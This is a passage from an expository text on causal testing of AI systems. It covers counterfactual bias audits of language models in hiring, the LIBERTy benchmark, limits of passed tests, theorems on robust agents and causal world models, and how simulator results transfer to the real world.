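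Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong, because a difference of 0.09 points is about 4% of the penalty for too little experience. With so many scored pairs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, though they could still decide who gets the job when candidates are nearly tied. The model relied more on skills and on social and demographic attributes when it ranked candidates side by side in a preliminary test than when it scored them one at a time. A recruiter who uses a model to rank applicants therefore can't rely on a test of individual scores.

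The result covers one model and mainly one occupation, with all prompts in French. The team left out female Arabic names because few such freelancers work in that occupation on the platform. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because the platform used it, which makes the audit relevant to real decisions there, but the audit gives little evidence about other models.

### Generating whole texts from an SCM

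Varying each attribute separately can't show what happens when one attribute influences another. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCMs for three kinds of text. A model must predict a job applicant's quality from a personal statement, a nurse's risk of workplace violence from an interview about their work, or a disease from a medical forum post.

In the SCM for job applicants, gender, race and age affect education. Education affects work experience, certificates, socioeconomic status and volunteering. Two of its equations are:

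- education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
- quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise

Each category has a number, and the SCM rounds each result to the nearest category. For example, race runs from 0 to 3 (Black, Hispanic, White, Asian), and education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The SCM is a crude picture of society that the team based loosely on American labour statistics. No arrow in the SCM runs directly from race to quality.

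After the SCM generates an applicant's attributes, GPT-4o turns them into a personal statement. It also receives a persona, with details such as why the applicant chose the career, and a template that sets the structure of the text. The persona and template act as noise variables. They make the texts varied, and keeping them fixed gives the original and the counterfactual the same basic story.

To find out what a statement would have looked like if the applicant had been of another race, the method follows Pearl's three steps:

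1. Abduction recovers the noise behind the original text. The team recorded all the noise values, the persona and the template when they generated it, so they only need to look them up. Take a Black woman aged 33 to 44 whose education noise was 0. Her race and gender both count as 0 and her age group as 1, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she finished her education at high school.
2. Action sets her race to White, which counts as 2.
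3. Prediction recalculates everything that race affects, using the same noise. Her education is now 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. Her experience and certificates may change as well. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the updated attributes, with the same persona and template.

In one published example, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also changed the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care, because gender affects department in that structural causal model (SCM).

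The counterfactuals are exact only if GPT-4o always writes the same text from the same prompt. The team set GPT-4o's temperature to 0 for this reason, but the Thinking Machines experiment showed that this setting doesn't guarantee identical texts. GPT-4o can also introduce other differences. In another published pair, only socioeconomic status changed, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentioned leading teams. If a model gives that applicant a higher score, the reason may be the mention of leadership.

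Human checkers found 94.2% of the intended attributes in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the job statements. The team suggests that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content more heavily.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues tested five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on texts from the SCMs, and gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 only instructions. They measured sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Zero means no change, and 2 means that all the probability moved from one answer to another. The true effect is the corresponding change in the outcome according to the SCM.

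| | Applicants: race | Applicants: gender | Applicants: age | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| T5 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
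| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |

The team concludes that GPT-4o responds little to demographic attributes, probably because of further training after its initial training on text. The results for job applicants fit this conclusion, but in the violence task GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.724, the highest of any model and well above the true effect of 0.484. Its low scores are also not specific to demographics, since in the medical task it was less sensitive than the trained models to a symptom, general weakness (0.215 against 0.376 to 0.512). Neither GPT-4o nor Llama-3.1 had seen examples from the SCMs, so they could not have learned how strong the invented effects were.

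The scores don't show how GPT-4o behaves without instructions about demographic information. The prompt for job applicants told the model to use both professional and demographic information, and the prompt for nurses listed race among the factors known to be linked to violence.

The high score could also come from the structure of the SCM. Ignoring rounding, one step up the race scale lowers the risk of violence by 0.2 directly, but raises it by 0.2 through the nurse's department. With smaller effects through licence and seniority, the total is about −0.1. A model that ignored race but judged the department correctly would miss the direct effect, so its response would be about twice as strong as the SCM's and in the opposite direction. It would look too sensitive to race without using it. We cannot tell from the scores whether a model is doing this or reading the nurse's race and responding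 too strongly.

The measure uses absolute changes, so random differences between two texts add to it instead of cancelling out. A useful negative control would measure how much the model's answer changes between two generated texts with the same attributes but slightly different wording. Without this control, readers cannot tell how much of a score such as 0.208 is due to gender.

### Should a model match the simulated effect of race?

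A model's sensitivity can match the true effect even if the model gets the answers wrong, because sensitivity measures how much the answers change, not whether they change in the right direction. Toker and colleagues judged that, of the trained models, Qwen-2.5 best reflected the causal structure of the data. But it was right about only 49.3% of job applicants, compared with 66% for DeBERTa and 70% for T5.

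Two different kinds of model could show the correct effect of race. In the SCM, race affects an applicant's quality only through education. A model that ignored race and judged education, experience and the other qualifications correctly would reproduce the true effect of 0.636. A model that ignored education and used race to guess it could produce a similar effect, but it would score two applicants with the same qualifications differently because of their race.

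The hiring test at Malt can distinguish these models because it changes the name and keeps the qualifications the same. To do the same with LIBERTy, a tester would change the applicant's race but hold education and its effects fixed. The true direct effect of race is zero, which is the right target for a hiring model. The indirect effect through education has to be judged separately. A society that considers unequal access to education unjust might not want employers to extend that inequality to hiring, even if education predicts performance.

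Race has a direct effect on violence in that SCM, but it is not always acceptable for a model to use a factor that causes the outcome. Using race might be acceptable if the aim were to offer nurses protection, but not if a hospital used the predictions to decide whom to hire.

The team uses its SCMs to measure causal effects within the models and to test whether methods for explaining those models give the right answers. It does not recommend that hiring systems imitate the SCMs.

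### Scoring explanations against known effects

Explanation methods are hard to check when nobody knows how much a concept influences a model's decisions. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, measures this influence using restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept. The difference between a model's answers to the two versions is the reference effect against which explanations are checked. LIBERTy replaces the human edits with texts generated from a structural causal model (SCM).

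Toker and colleagues used two scores. The error score averages three measures of the distance between the estimated and reference effects, and 0 is perfect. The order score measures how often the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes, such as a different race and a different education, has the larger effect on each possible answer. A perfect order score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5 if there were no ties.

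| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on all predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Matching estimates the effect of a different race on one applicant's score without writing any new text. It finds the three most similar statements by applicants of that race and compares the model's scores. The best version measured similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the outcome. It was much more accurate when the model under test was also a trained DeBERTa (an error of 0.16 and an order score of 0.88) than when it was GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). This resemblance probably improved its average, so the GPT-4o figures are a better guide for someone auditing a large commercial model.

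Counterfactuals written by a language model had been the best method on CEBaB but did little better than guessing on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models edit text in much the same way, changing the words about one concept and leaving most of the rest alone, so a language model's edits resemble the human edits in CEBaB. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's race can also change their education, experience and certificates. Without access to LIBERTy's equations, the language model can't calculate how much these should change.

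That explanation is convincing, but it also means that the two benchmarks measure partly different effects. LIBERTy measures a total effect, while a minimal edit comes closer to measuring a direct effect. A method could therefore do badly on LIBERTy and still be useful for checking whether a model responds to an applicant's stated race when their qualifications stay the same.

The team tried to help the language model by telling it which concepts the change could affect. In a comparison of four prompts on job statements, this prompt had an error of 0.57 and an order score of 0.54. A simpler prompt that only listed all the concepts did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 and an order score of 0.58. Naming the affected concepts evidently did not replace knowing how strongly they depend on each other.

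These weaknesses could lead an auditor to miss the importance of race in GPT-4o's assessment of job applicants. The three concepts with the largest total effects were work experience, education and race, but the best matching method listed education, work experience and age, and the counterfactual method listed education, work experience and socioeconomic status.

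## What can a passed test miss?

A system can pass every causal test in a simulator and still rely on a shortcut. Some tests are impossible to fail, such as the stability test that deleted the objects CADET had already masked. Even a sound test covers only the factors that someone thought to vary, in the combinations that occurred during testing.

### Combinations nobody ran

A driving simulator with 20 factors that each have two values, such as day or night, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. At CARLA's average of 13 minutes a run, trying each one once would take about 26 years on one machine. If a 21st such factor matters but nobody thinks to vary it, those million runs would still miss half of the combinations.

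Testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Twenty factors with two values each form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, for a total of 760 pairings. One run covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen runs can cover them all. In the first run, every factor has its first value. Each factor then takes its second value in four of the other seven runs, with a different set of four for each factor. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 20 factors. In the first run, any two factors both have their first value. Because their sets of four differ, each has its second value at least once while the other has its first. Two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so both factors have their second value together at least once.

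Such a set of runs is called a covering array. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), covering arrays are the most common type of test suite in that field. A fault that needs three factors together can escape one that covers only pairs, as this example with three factors shows:

| Run | Rain | Night | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
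| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of settings, but no run has a pedestrian on a rainy night, so a car that overlooks pedestrians only on rainy nights would pass. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this kind of testing relies on the assumption that most failures are caused by a combination of only a few factors. A clean result doesn't confirm that this is true of the system under test.

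Setting every factor at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their 12, is a good alternative when the tester can do many runs. If each factor has two values and is set by a fair coin toss, a given setting of three factors comes up in one run in eight on average. Twenty factors have 9,120 such settings, and the chance that 100 random runs miss at least one of them is below 1.5%. But if a fault appears only when ten factors have particular values, that combination comes up in only one run in 1,024 on average. If the system fails only some of the time under that combination, the tester needs even more runs.

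### No failures in 1,000 rollouts

A tester who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails in a share p of rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, the probability of n rollouts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all 1,000 rollouts, the upper limit on its failure rate p is 0.00299, or about 0.3%. A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit after n rollouts without a failure is roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in a million therefore requires about three million rollouts, which would take 74 years in CARLA on one machine.

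The rollouts must be independent. If a tester runs 100 seeds on each of 10 randomly chosen maps and failure depends entirely on the map, the tester has only 10 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%.

A passed test is also weaker evidence if the developer tested several systems and chose one that passed. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail in 0.3% of rollouts, each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. The developer would have to test the chosen version on new rollouts.

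Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a share w of later rollouts involves conditions that never came up in the test, and the system fails there at a rate r:

overall failure rate = (1 − w)p + wr

The 1,000 clean rollouts put an upper limit on p but leave r anywhere from 0 to 1. Even if w is only 1%, the upper limit on the overall rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%. Another million rollouts in agent A's usual grass-and-sand mazes would have tightened the limit on p, but they would not have shown that the agent almost never reached the pill when the floor indicated the wrong direction.

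### Edits that change something else

An edit can change more than the tester intended. If the two effects add up, the tester measures

measured change = effect of the factor + effect of the side effect

A test can miss a shortcut when the side effect of an edit cancels out the effect of removing the object. Suppose a planner brakes for billboards. Erasing a billboard from the image should make the planned path longer, but the software leaves a slightly blurred patch. If the planner slows down for the patch instead, the plan stays the same and the planner passes the test. Yang and colleagues measured such side effects separately by pasting patches onto empty road, a form of negative control.

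Names cause a similar problem in hiring tests, because a name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Suppose a test changes the name on an application, and the model deducts 0.2 points for the ethnicity the new name suggests but adds 0.2 for the wealthy background it suggests. The score doesn't change, although the model relies on both. Using several names for each ethnic group, some that suggest wealth and some that don't, would separate the two effects.

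### Cues that stand in for each other

Changing one factor alone can show no effect because another factor leads to the same decision. For example, if a self-driving car moves off at a junction when the light is green or when the car in the next lane moves off, changing the light from green to red won't affect its decision while the other car is moving off.

| Light | Car in the next lane | Decision |
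|---|---|---|
| green | moves | go |
| green | waits | go |
| red | moves | go |
| red | waits | stop |

A tester suspects that a driving system copies other cars. In the recorded scenes, the light is green and the neighbouring car moves. When the tester holds that car still, the system goes anyway, so its measured reliance on the neighbour is zero. The shortcut appears only when the system's light is red and the neighbouring car moves, for instance because the next lane has its own green arrow. The system then follows that car and runs the red light.

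If the tester sets both cues independently, reliance on the neighbour is 1 − P(green), because the neighbour affects the decision only when the light is red. With a fair coin toss for each cue, reliance is 0.5. If 95% of the test scenes have a green light, reliance is 0.05, which is easy to miss in a small sample. If a system acts on any one of k cues, and each is set by an independent fair coin toss, its reliance on each cue is 1/2^(k−1), or about 0.06 for five cues.

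A covering array for pairs would include a red light with a moving neighbour, so it would catch this fault. With three interchangeable cues, the tester would need to set three factors together, removing two cues and leaving the third.

### Equal scores, different models

When two cues occur together in the training data, a model can learn to use either one and score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from genetics. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so models that predict a trait usually include just one variant from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, using different variants from the clusters. The models were about equally accurate for British people, the group they were trained on, but their accuracy varied much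 more for people classed as non-British. A model's accuracy in one group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Sometimes a shortcut improves the score on such data, so the best-scoring model has to use it. When the process is underspecified, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, but nothing in the training ensures that the process will return that model.

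In their best-known experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger image classifier, from a shared starting point, varying only the seed and the initial weights in the last stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
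|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on the standard test, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images. The copies that did slightly better on the standard images were not clearly better on the distorted ones.

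Another experiment measured a shortcut directly. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The versions were about equally accurate at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A tester who examined only one version could have found the shortcut weak or strong, depending on the version.

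The effect has also appeared in more recent work. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both a grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it follows the grammar and 0% if it follows the word order. The researchers trained 80 copies with different seeds. In six-layer models, most copies scored 100% but some scored 0%, even though 90% of the sentences meant to steer the models favoured the grammatical rule. When that share was raised to 100%, some copies still followed the word-order rule.

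Larger models may be more consistent. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups on a multiple-choice exam, and one group scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same data, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports mostly consistent accuracy across fifty training runs, with two outliers. But models with similar predictions and benchmark scores may still rely on different factors. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of variation,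 in which models use different features to give the same answer to the same input.

A passed test therefore applies only to the model the tester ran. Retraining it on the same data with a new seed could produce a model that fails. A developer could train many copies and keep the one that does best under stress, but that copy may not keep its advantage on other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how well copies of a model resisted small changes to their input on one test set and then on another. The correlation between the two results was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars.

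### What success under every change would prove

Enough successful tests would rule out these problems, at least in theory. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof makes these main assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its score. Classifying an image usually fits this description, but steering a robot does not.
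- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. Otherwise, one fixed rule could always be right and the agent would not need to learn anything.
- The changes include every local intervention on every environment variable, even those the agent cannot observe. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a constant or with some function of that value, for example by flipping it. Random mixtures of these interventions also count.
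- After each change, the agent's regret is at most δ. Regret is the difference between the average score of the best possible policy and that of the agent. The agent may know which change has occurred.

If regret is zero, the agent's decisions under all these changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the score. The only exceptions are a few environments with exact numerical coincidences. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may be missing its weakest arrows.

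The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches between two decisions. Imagine a system that decides whether to close the roof of a greenhouse. Closing it scores 1 point more than leaving it open if it rains, and 1 point less if it stays dry. An analyst who knows these scores wants to find p, the probability of rain when the wind is set to west, without seeing any weather data. The analyst considers a mixture of two interventions and tells the system about it. With probability q, the wind is west and rain follows from its usual causes. Otherwise, the wind is west and the day is dry. The expected advantage of closing the roof is

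q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

An ideal system closes the roof when this is positive, so it switches at q = 1/(2p). If the analyst raises q gradually and the system switches at 0.625, p must be 0.8. The analyst then repeats the procedure with an east wind. If rain is unlikely, the second intervention has to make it rain. If the probability of rain differs from the first result, the wind affects the rain. The same method can then identify the causes of the wind, and so on up the graph.

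A system with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the analyst would estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84.

### Extensions and criticism

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) notes that the theorem covers only single agents making single decisions, and criticises as strong the assumption that actions don't affect the environment. Most agents in simulators violate this assumption. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

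In a sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The analyst offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, infers from its choice which one is more likely to succeed, and uses many such choices to estimate P. The error is at most

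√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is now the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to have learned these probabilities at all.

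An agent also needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals than to succeed under many changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan perfectly if it knows how each action changes the overall state, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. Testing an agent on many different tasks in one simulator therefore can't replace intervening on the simulator's variables.

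Both theorems assume that an agent performs well in every case they cover, which no tester can establish from samples. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version that needs only low average regret over a specified family of goals. This is closer to practice, because a tester can estimate an average from a random sample of goals. Nayebi also extended the approach to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything, but noted that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that are "never tested by the goals".

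A finite test still falls far short of the premise of the 2024 theorem. A two-valued factor has four local interventions: leave it alone, flip it, set it to one value, or set it to the other. Twenty such factors have 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of interventions, not counting mixtures. The tester would also have to change variables that the system cannot observe. A system that isn't told about those changes often can't adapt to them, so it would not meet the premise however well it was trained.

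Richens and Everitt expect that success under a smaller set of changes still implies some causal knowledge, but a few tests may reveal little. In the greenhouse example, suppose the analyst tries only q = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the system correctly leaves the roof open for the first two values and closes it for the others. If the system is ideal at every other value too, p could be anything from 0.67 to 1. Without that assumption, the four results don't limit p at all, since a table listing the right decision for each of those four values would also pass.

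## When do results from a simulator hold in the real world?

A driving system could handle every combination of factors in a simulator and still fail on the road, because the road differs from the simulator. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can use a causal effect measured in one setting to compute the effect in another. They call this transportability.

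### Reweighting a result for a new setting

In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group and reweight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

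P describes the setting of the experiment and P* the new setting, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The researchers need to run an experiment only in Los Angeles. For New York, they just need to know how many people are in each age group.

The same formula applies to simulators. Suppose a driving system makes errors in 2% of simulated scenes by day and in 10% at night. Its overall error rate depends on how much of the driving happens at night:

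- simulator with 20% night driving: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- city with 50% night driving: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

Reliance can change in the same way. The driving system that followed its neighbour through red lights relied on the neighbour only when its own light was red, so its average reliance would be lower in a city where red lights are rarer than in the simulator. If testers report reliance separately for each condition, others can work out the average for their own setting.

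The formula assumes that, within each group z, the treatment has the same effect in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim make this assumption explicit with a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes, labelled S, that point to every variable whose equation or noise may differ between the settings. Leaving out an arrow from S to a variable means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. The formula is valid if the treatment does not affect z and if, once the arrows into x are deleted, holding x and z fixed blocks every path from S to y. If S points to every variable, we can learn nothing about the new setting from the experiment.

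In the driving example, S can point to the time of day but not to anything else that affects errors. Suppose the simulator has only dry nights, while half of the city's nights are wet. Headlights reflected in the wet road raise the system's error rate to 30% on those nights. Its average error rate at night in the city is then 20% rather than 10%, and its overall rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, almost twice the predicted 6%.

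A tester whose simulator can produce wet roads could solve this by separating wet nights from dry ones. If the simulator can't produce them, reweighting won't recover the 30%, because there are no wet nights to measure. Camera images pose a similar problem, since rendered images differ from real ones in every scene. SimLingo, which was trained in a simulator, did poorly on real images in the pedestrian test, and a different mix of weather and traffic would not have corrected for that.

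### Choosing the wrong groups

Reweighting can also go wrong if z is only a proxy for the variable that affects the error rate. Suppose the tester records the hour instead of whether it is dark. Between 6 and 10 p.m., 80% of the simulated scenes are dark, so the error rate for those hours is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. In a city in summer, where only 25% of the driving in those hours is in the dark, the rate is 4%. The simulated rate for those hours doesn't apply to the city, even though the system responds to darkness the same way in both settings.

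In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers want to apply the average result of a Los Angeles trial to New York. They have no record of people's ages, so they use language proficiency as a proxy, and the scores differ between the cities. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the trial's result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it may need adjusting. The recorded data could look identical in both cases, so the researchers need outside knowledge of why the scores differ.

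If the treatment affects z, the formula must use P*(z | do(x)) instead of P*(z). For example, a driving system partly determines its own distance from the car ahead, so P*(z | do(x)) is the distribution of distances in the city with this system driving. Recordings of human drivers don't provide that distribution. Suppose the system makes errors in 1% of scenes when the distance is long and in 10% when it is short. If human drivers in the city keep a short distance 20% of the time, using their distances gives an error rate of 2.8%. But if the system would keep a short distance 50% of the time, its error rate would be 5.5%.

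### Can real data certify a simulator?

A simulator's code fixes the causal graph of the simulated world, but it is a hypothesis that the real world has the same graph. Toker and colleagues, for example, state that LIBERTy's graphs do not mirror the world. If simulated pedestrians ignore approaching cars, the graph has no arrow from the car's speed to the pedestrian's next step, whereas a real pedestrian may stop or run. A tester can still use such a simulator to measure what the system relies on in simulation, but needs a more accurate one to predict how often the system will hit someone in the real world.

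*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) studies how to check a simulator against real records. A digital twin simulates a particular real process, such as a patient's body or a jet engine, to predict the results of different actions. In the paper, a twin is interventionally correct if it gives the same distribution of outcomes as the real process for every sequence of actions and every starting state.

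Observational records alone, however numerous, cannot establish that a simulator is accurate. They show what happened to patients under the treatments they received, but not what would have happened under other treatments. Two real processes could produce identical records and still respond differently if doctors changed their decisions, and a simulator cannot match both. Certifying a simulator from these records requires further assumptions, most commonly that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. A randomised trial can guarantee this, but Cornish and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for most medical records.

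Records can, however, show that a twin is wrong. The method builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Suppose 70% of a group of patients received a certain dose of fluid, and their heart rate an hour later averaged 100 beats per minute. Nobody knows what the heart rates of the other 30% would have been with that dose, but suppose they would have been between 60 and 140. The average for the whole group under that dose must then lie between these limits:

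- lower limit: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88
- upper limit: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = 112

A twin that predicts an average of 118 is wrong no matter how the doctors chose whom to treat, but one that predicts 105 may be right or wrong.

The bounds widen as fewer patients receive the treatment being tested, which is a problem for sequences of several treatments. Cornish and colleagues therefore use subgroups defined partly by how patients' conditions change during treatment. For example, many patients whose blood pressure stays low after one dose will receive another, so the bounds for that subgroup can be narrower. If a patient's treatment departs from the sequence being tested, the researchers check subgroup membership using only the record up to that point. They proved that tightening these bounds requires additional assumptions.

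### Testing a simulated patient

Cornish and colleagues tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, on records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis from a hospital in Boston. The records covered each patient's first four hours in intensive care, and the treatments were combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They used 5% of the records to choose their hypotheses and the rest to test them. They ran Pulse 26,115 times from the starting states of real patients.

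They tested 1,442 hypotheses. Each stated that Pulse's average for some quantity, subgroup and treatment sequence was above the lower bound or below the upper one. After correcting for the number of tests, they found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities they examined. The table shows four of them.

| Quantity | Direction of Pulse's error | Hypotheses rejected | Rejected with Manski's original bounds |
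|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | too low | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | too high | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | too low | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in the blood | too high | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |

Simply comparing the simulated averages with those of patients who received the same treatment could mislead. In one pair of examples involving blood bicarbonate, the method rejected Pulse's prediction in the case where the simulated and real averages were closer. It did not reject the prediction in the other case, where confounding could have explained the larger difference.

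The results give developers specific errors to investigate, but they don't show that the other predictions are right, because many bounds may have been too wide to detect an error. A rejection also doesn't show which part of the simulation is wrong. For instance, the team grouped each hour's doses into 25 combinations, so some of the mismatch may come from that simplification rather than from Pulse's physiology. Cornish and colleagues also assume that future patients will resemble those in the records.

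The same method could test a driving simulator against recorded drives, but it would be weakest for rare actions, which matter most in safety tests. Suppose drivers brake hard in 1% of comparable situations. The recordings don't show what would have happened if they had braked hard in the other 99%, so the bounds on the outcome of hard braking would cover 99% of the possible range, and almost any simulator would pass. Test-track experiments would be far more informative about these actions.

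### A real experiment with known causes

Researchers can also build a real system whose causes they control. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera, several sensors and two rotating filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. The team set the levels of red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, then tested whether causal representation learning, a family of methods that try to infer underlying causes from data such as images, could recover these five inputs.

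The tunnel should have been an easy case, because it met the field's core assumptions and its images were simpler than those in common synthetic benchmarks. The team chose one method from each of three approaches, and all three failed to achieve their goals:

- Contrastive CRL compares data from before and after interventions. The correlation between its results and the true causes averaged only 0.285, and it produced very different causal graphs from different random starting points.
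- A multiview method looks for causes that two sets of measurements share. It could not properly separate the angle of one filter from the other causes, even when one of the two sets was a sensor reading that matched that angle almost perfectly.
- CITRIS uses sequences in which it is told which cause has been changed at each step. The variables it learned accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the causes they were supposed to represent.

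Noise or other features of real data might explain these failures. To check, Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a simulator that produced noise-free images and measurements from the same inputs. Contrastive CRL improved greatly, with an average correlation of 0.891, and the wrong arrows in its graph fell from 7.6 to 2.0. They concluded that this method is highly sensitive to noise. The other two methods did little better on the synthetic data than on the real data, so the difference between simulation and reality was not their main problem. Gamella and colleagues say results are hard to reproduce because they depend heavily on choices such as network design and training settings.

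Without the synthetic data, the team might have blamed all three failures on the real world. A tester whose driving system fails on the road could make a similar comparison by recreating those scenes in the simulator. If the system fails there too, the original test probably didn't include those scenes. If it succeeds, the cause is more likely something the simulator leaves out.

Gamella and colleagues stress that "only a negative result is truly informative", because a method that succeeded in the tunnel could still fail in a more complicated system. They also chose how the five inputs depended on one another, so the experiment doesn't test whether real causes are related the way these methods assume.

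### Learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, often given the actions of one participant. Driving companies and researchers increasingly use world models as simulators because the models can learn realistic scenes from recordings. But no one has written down a world model's causal rules, so testers have to check that it responds correctly to interventions before they use it to test anything else.

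In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (August 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to study this question. Developers often show a world model the start of a recorded drive, give it a different action for the car, and describe the resulting video as what would have happened. Suppose that a red car then came out of a side street in the recording. A model that receives only the video from before that moment has no information about the red car. It can generate a plausible future, but not the counterfactual for that drive, which must also account for what happened next in the recording.

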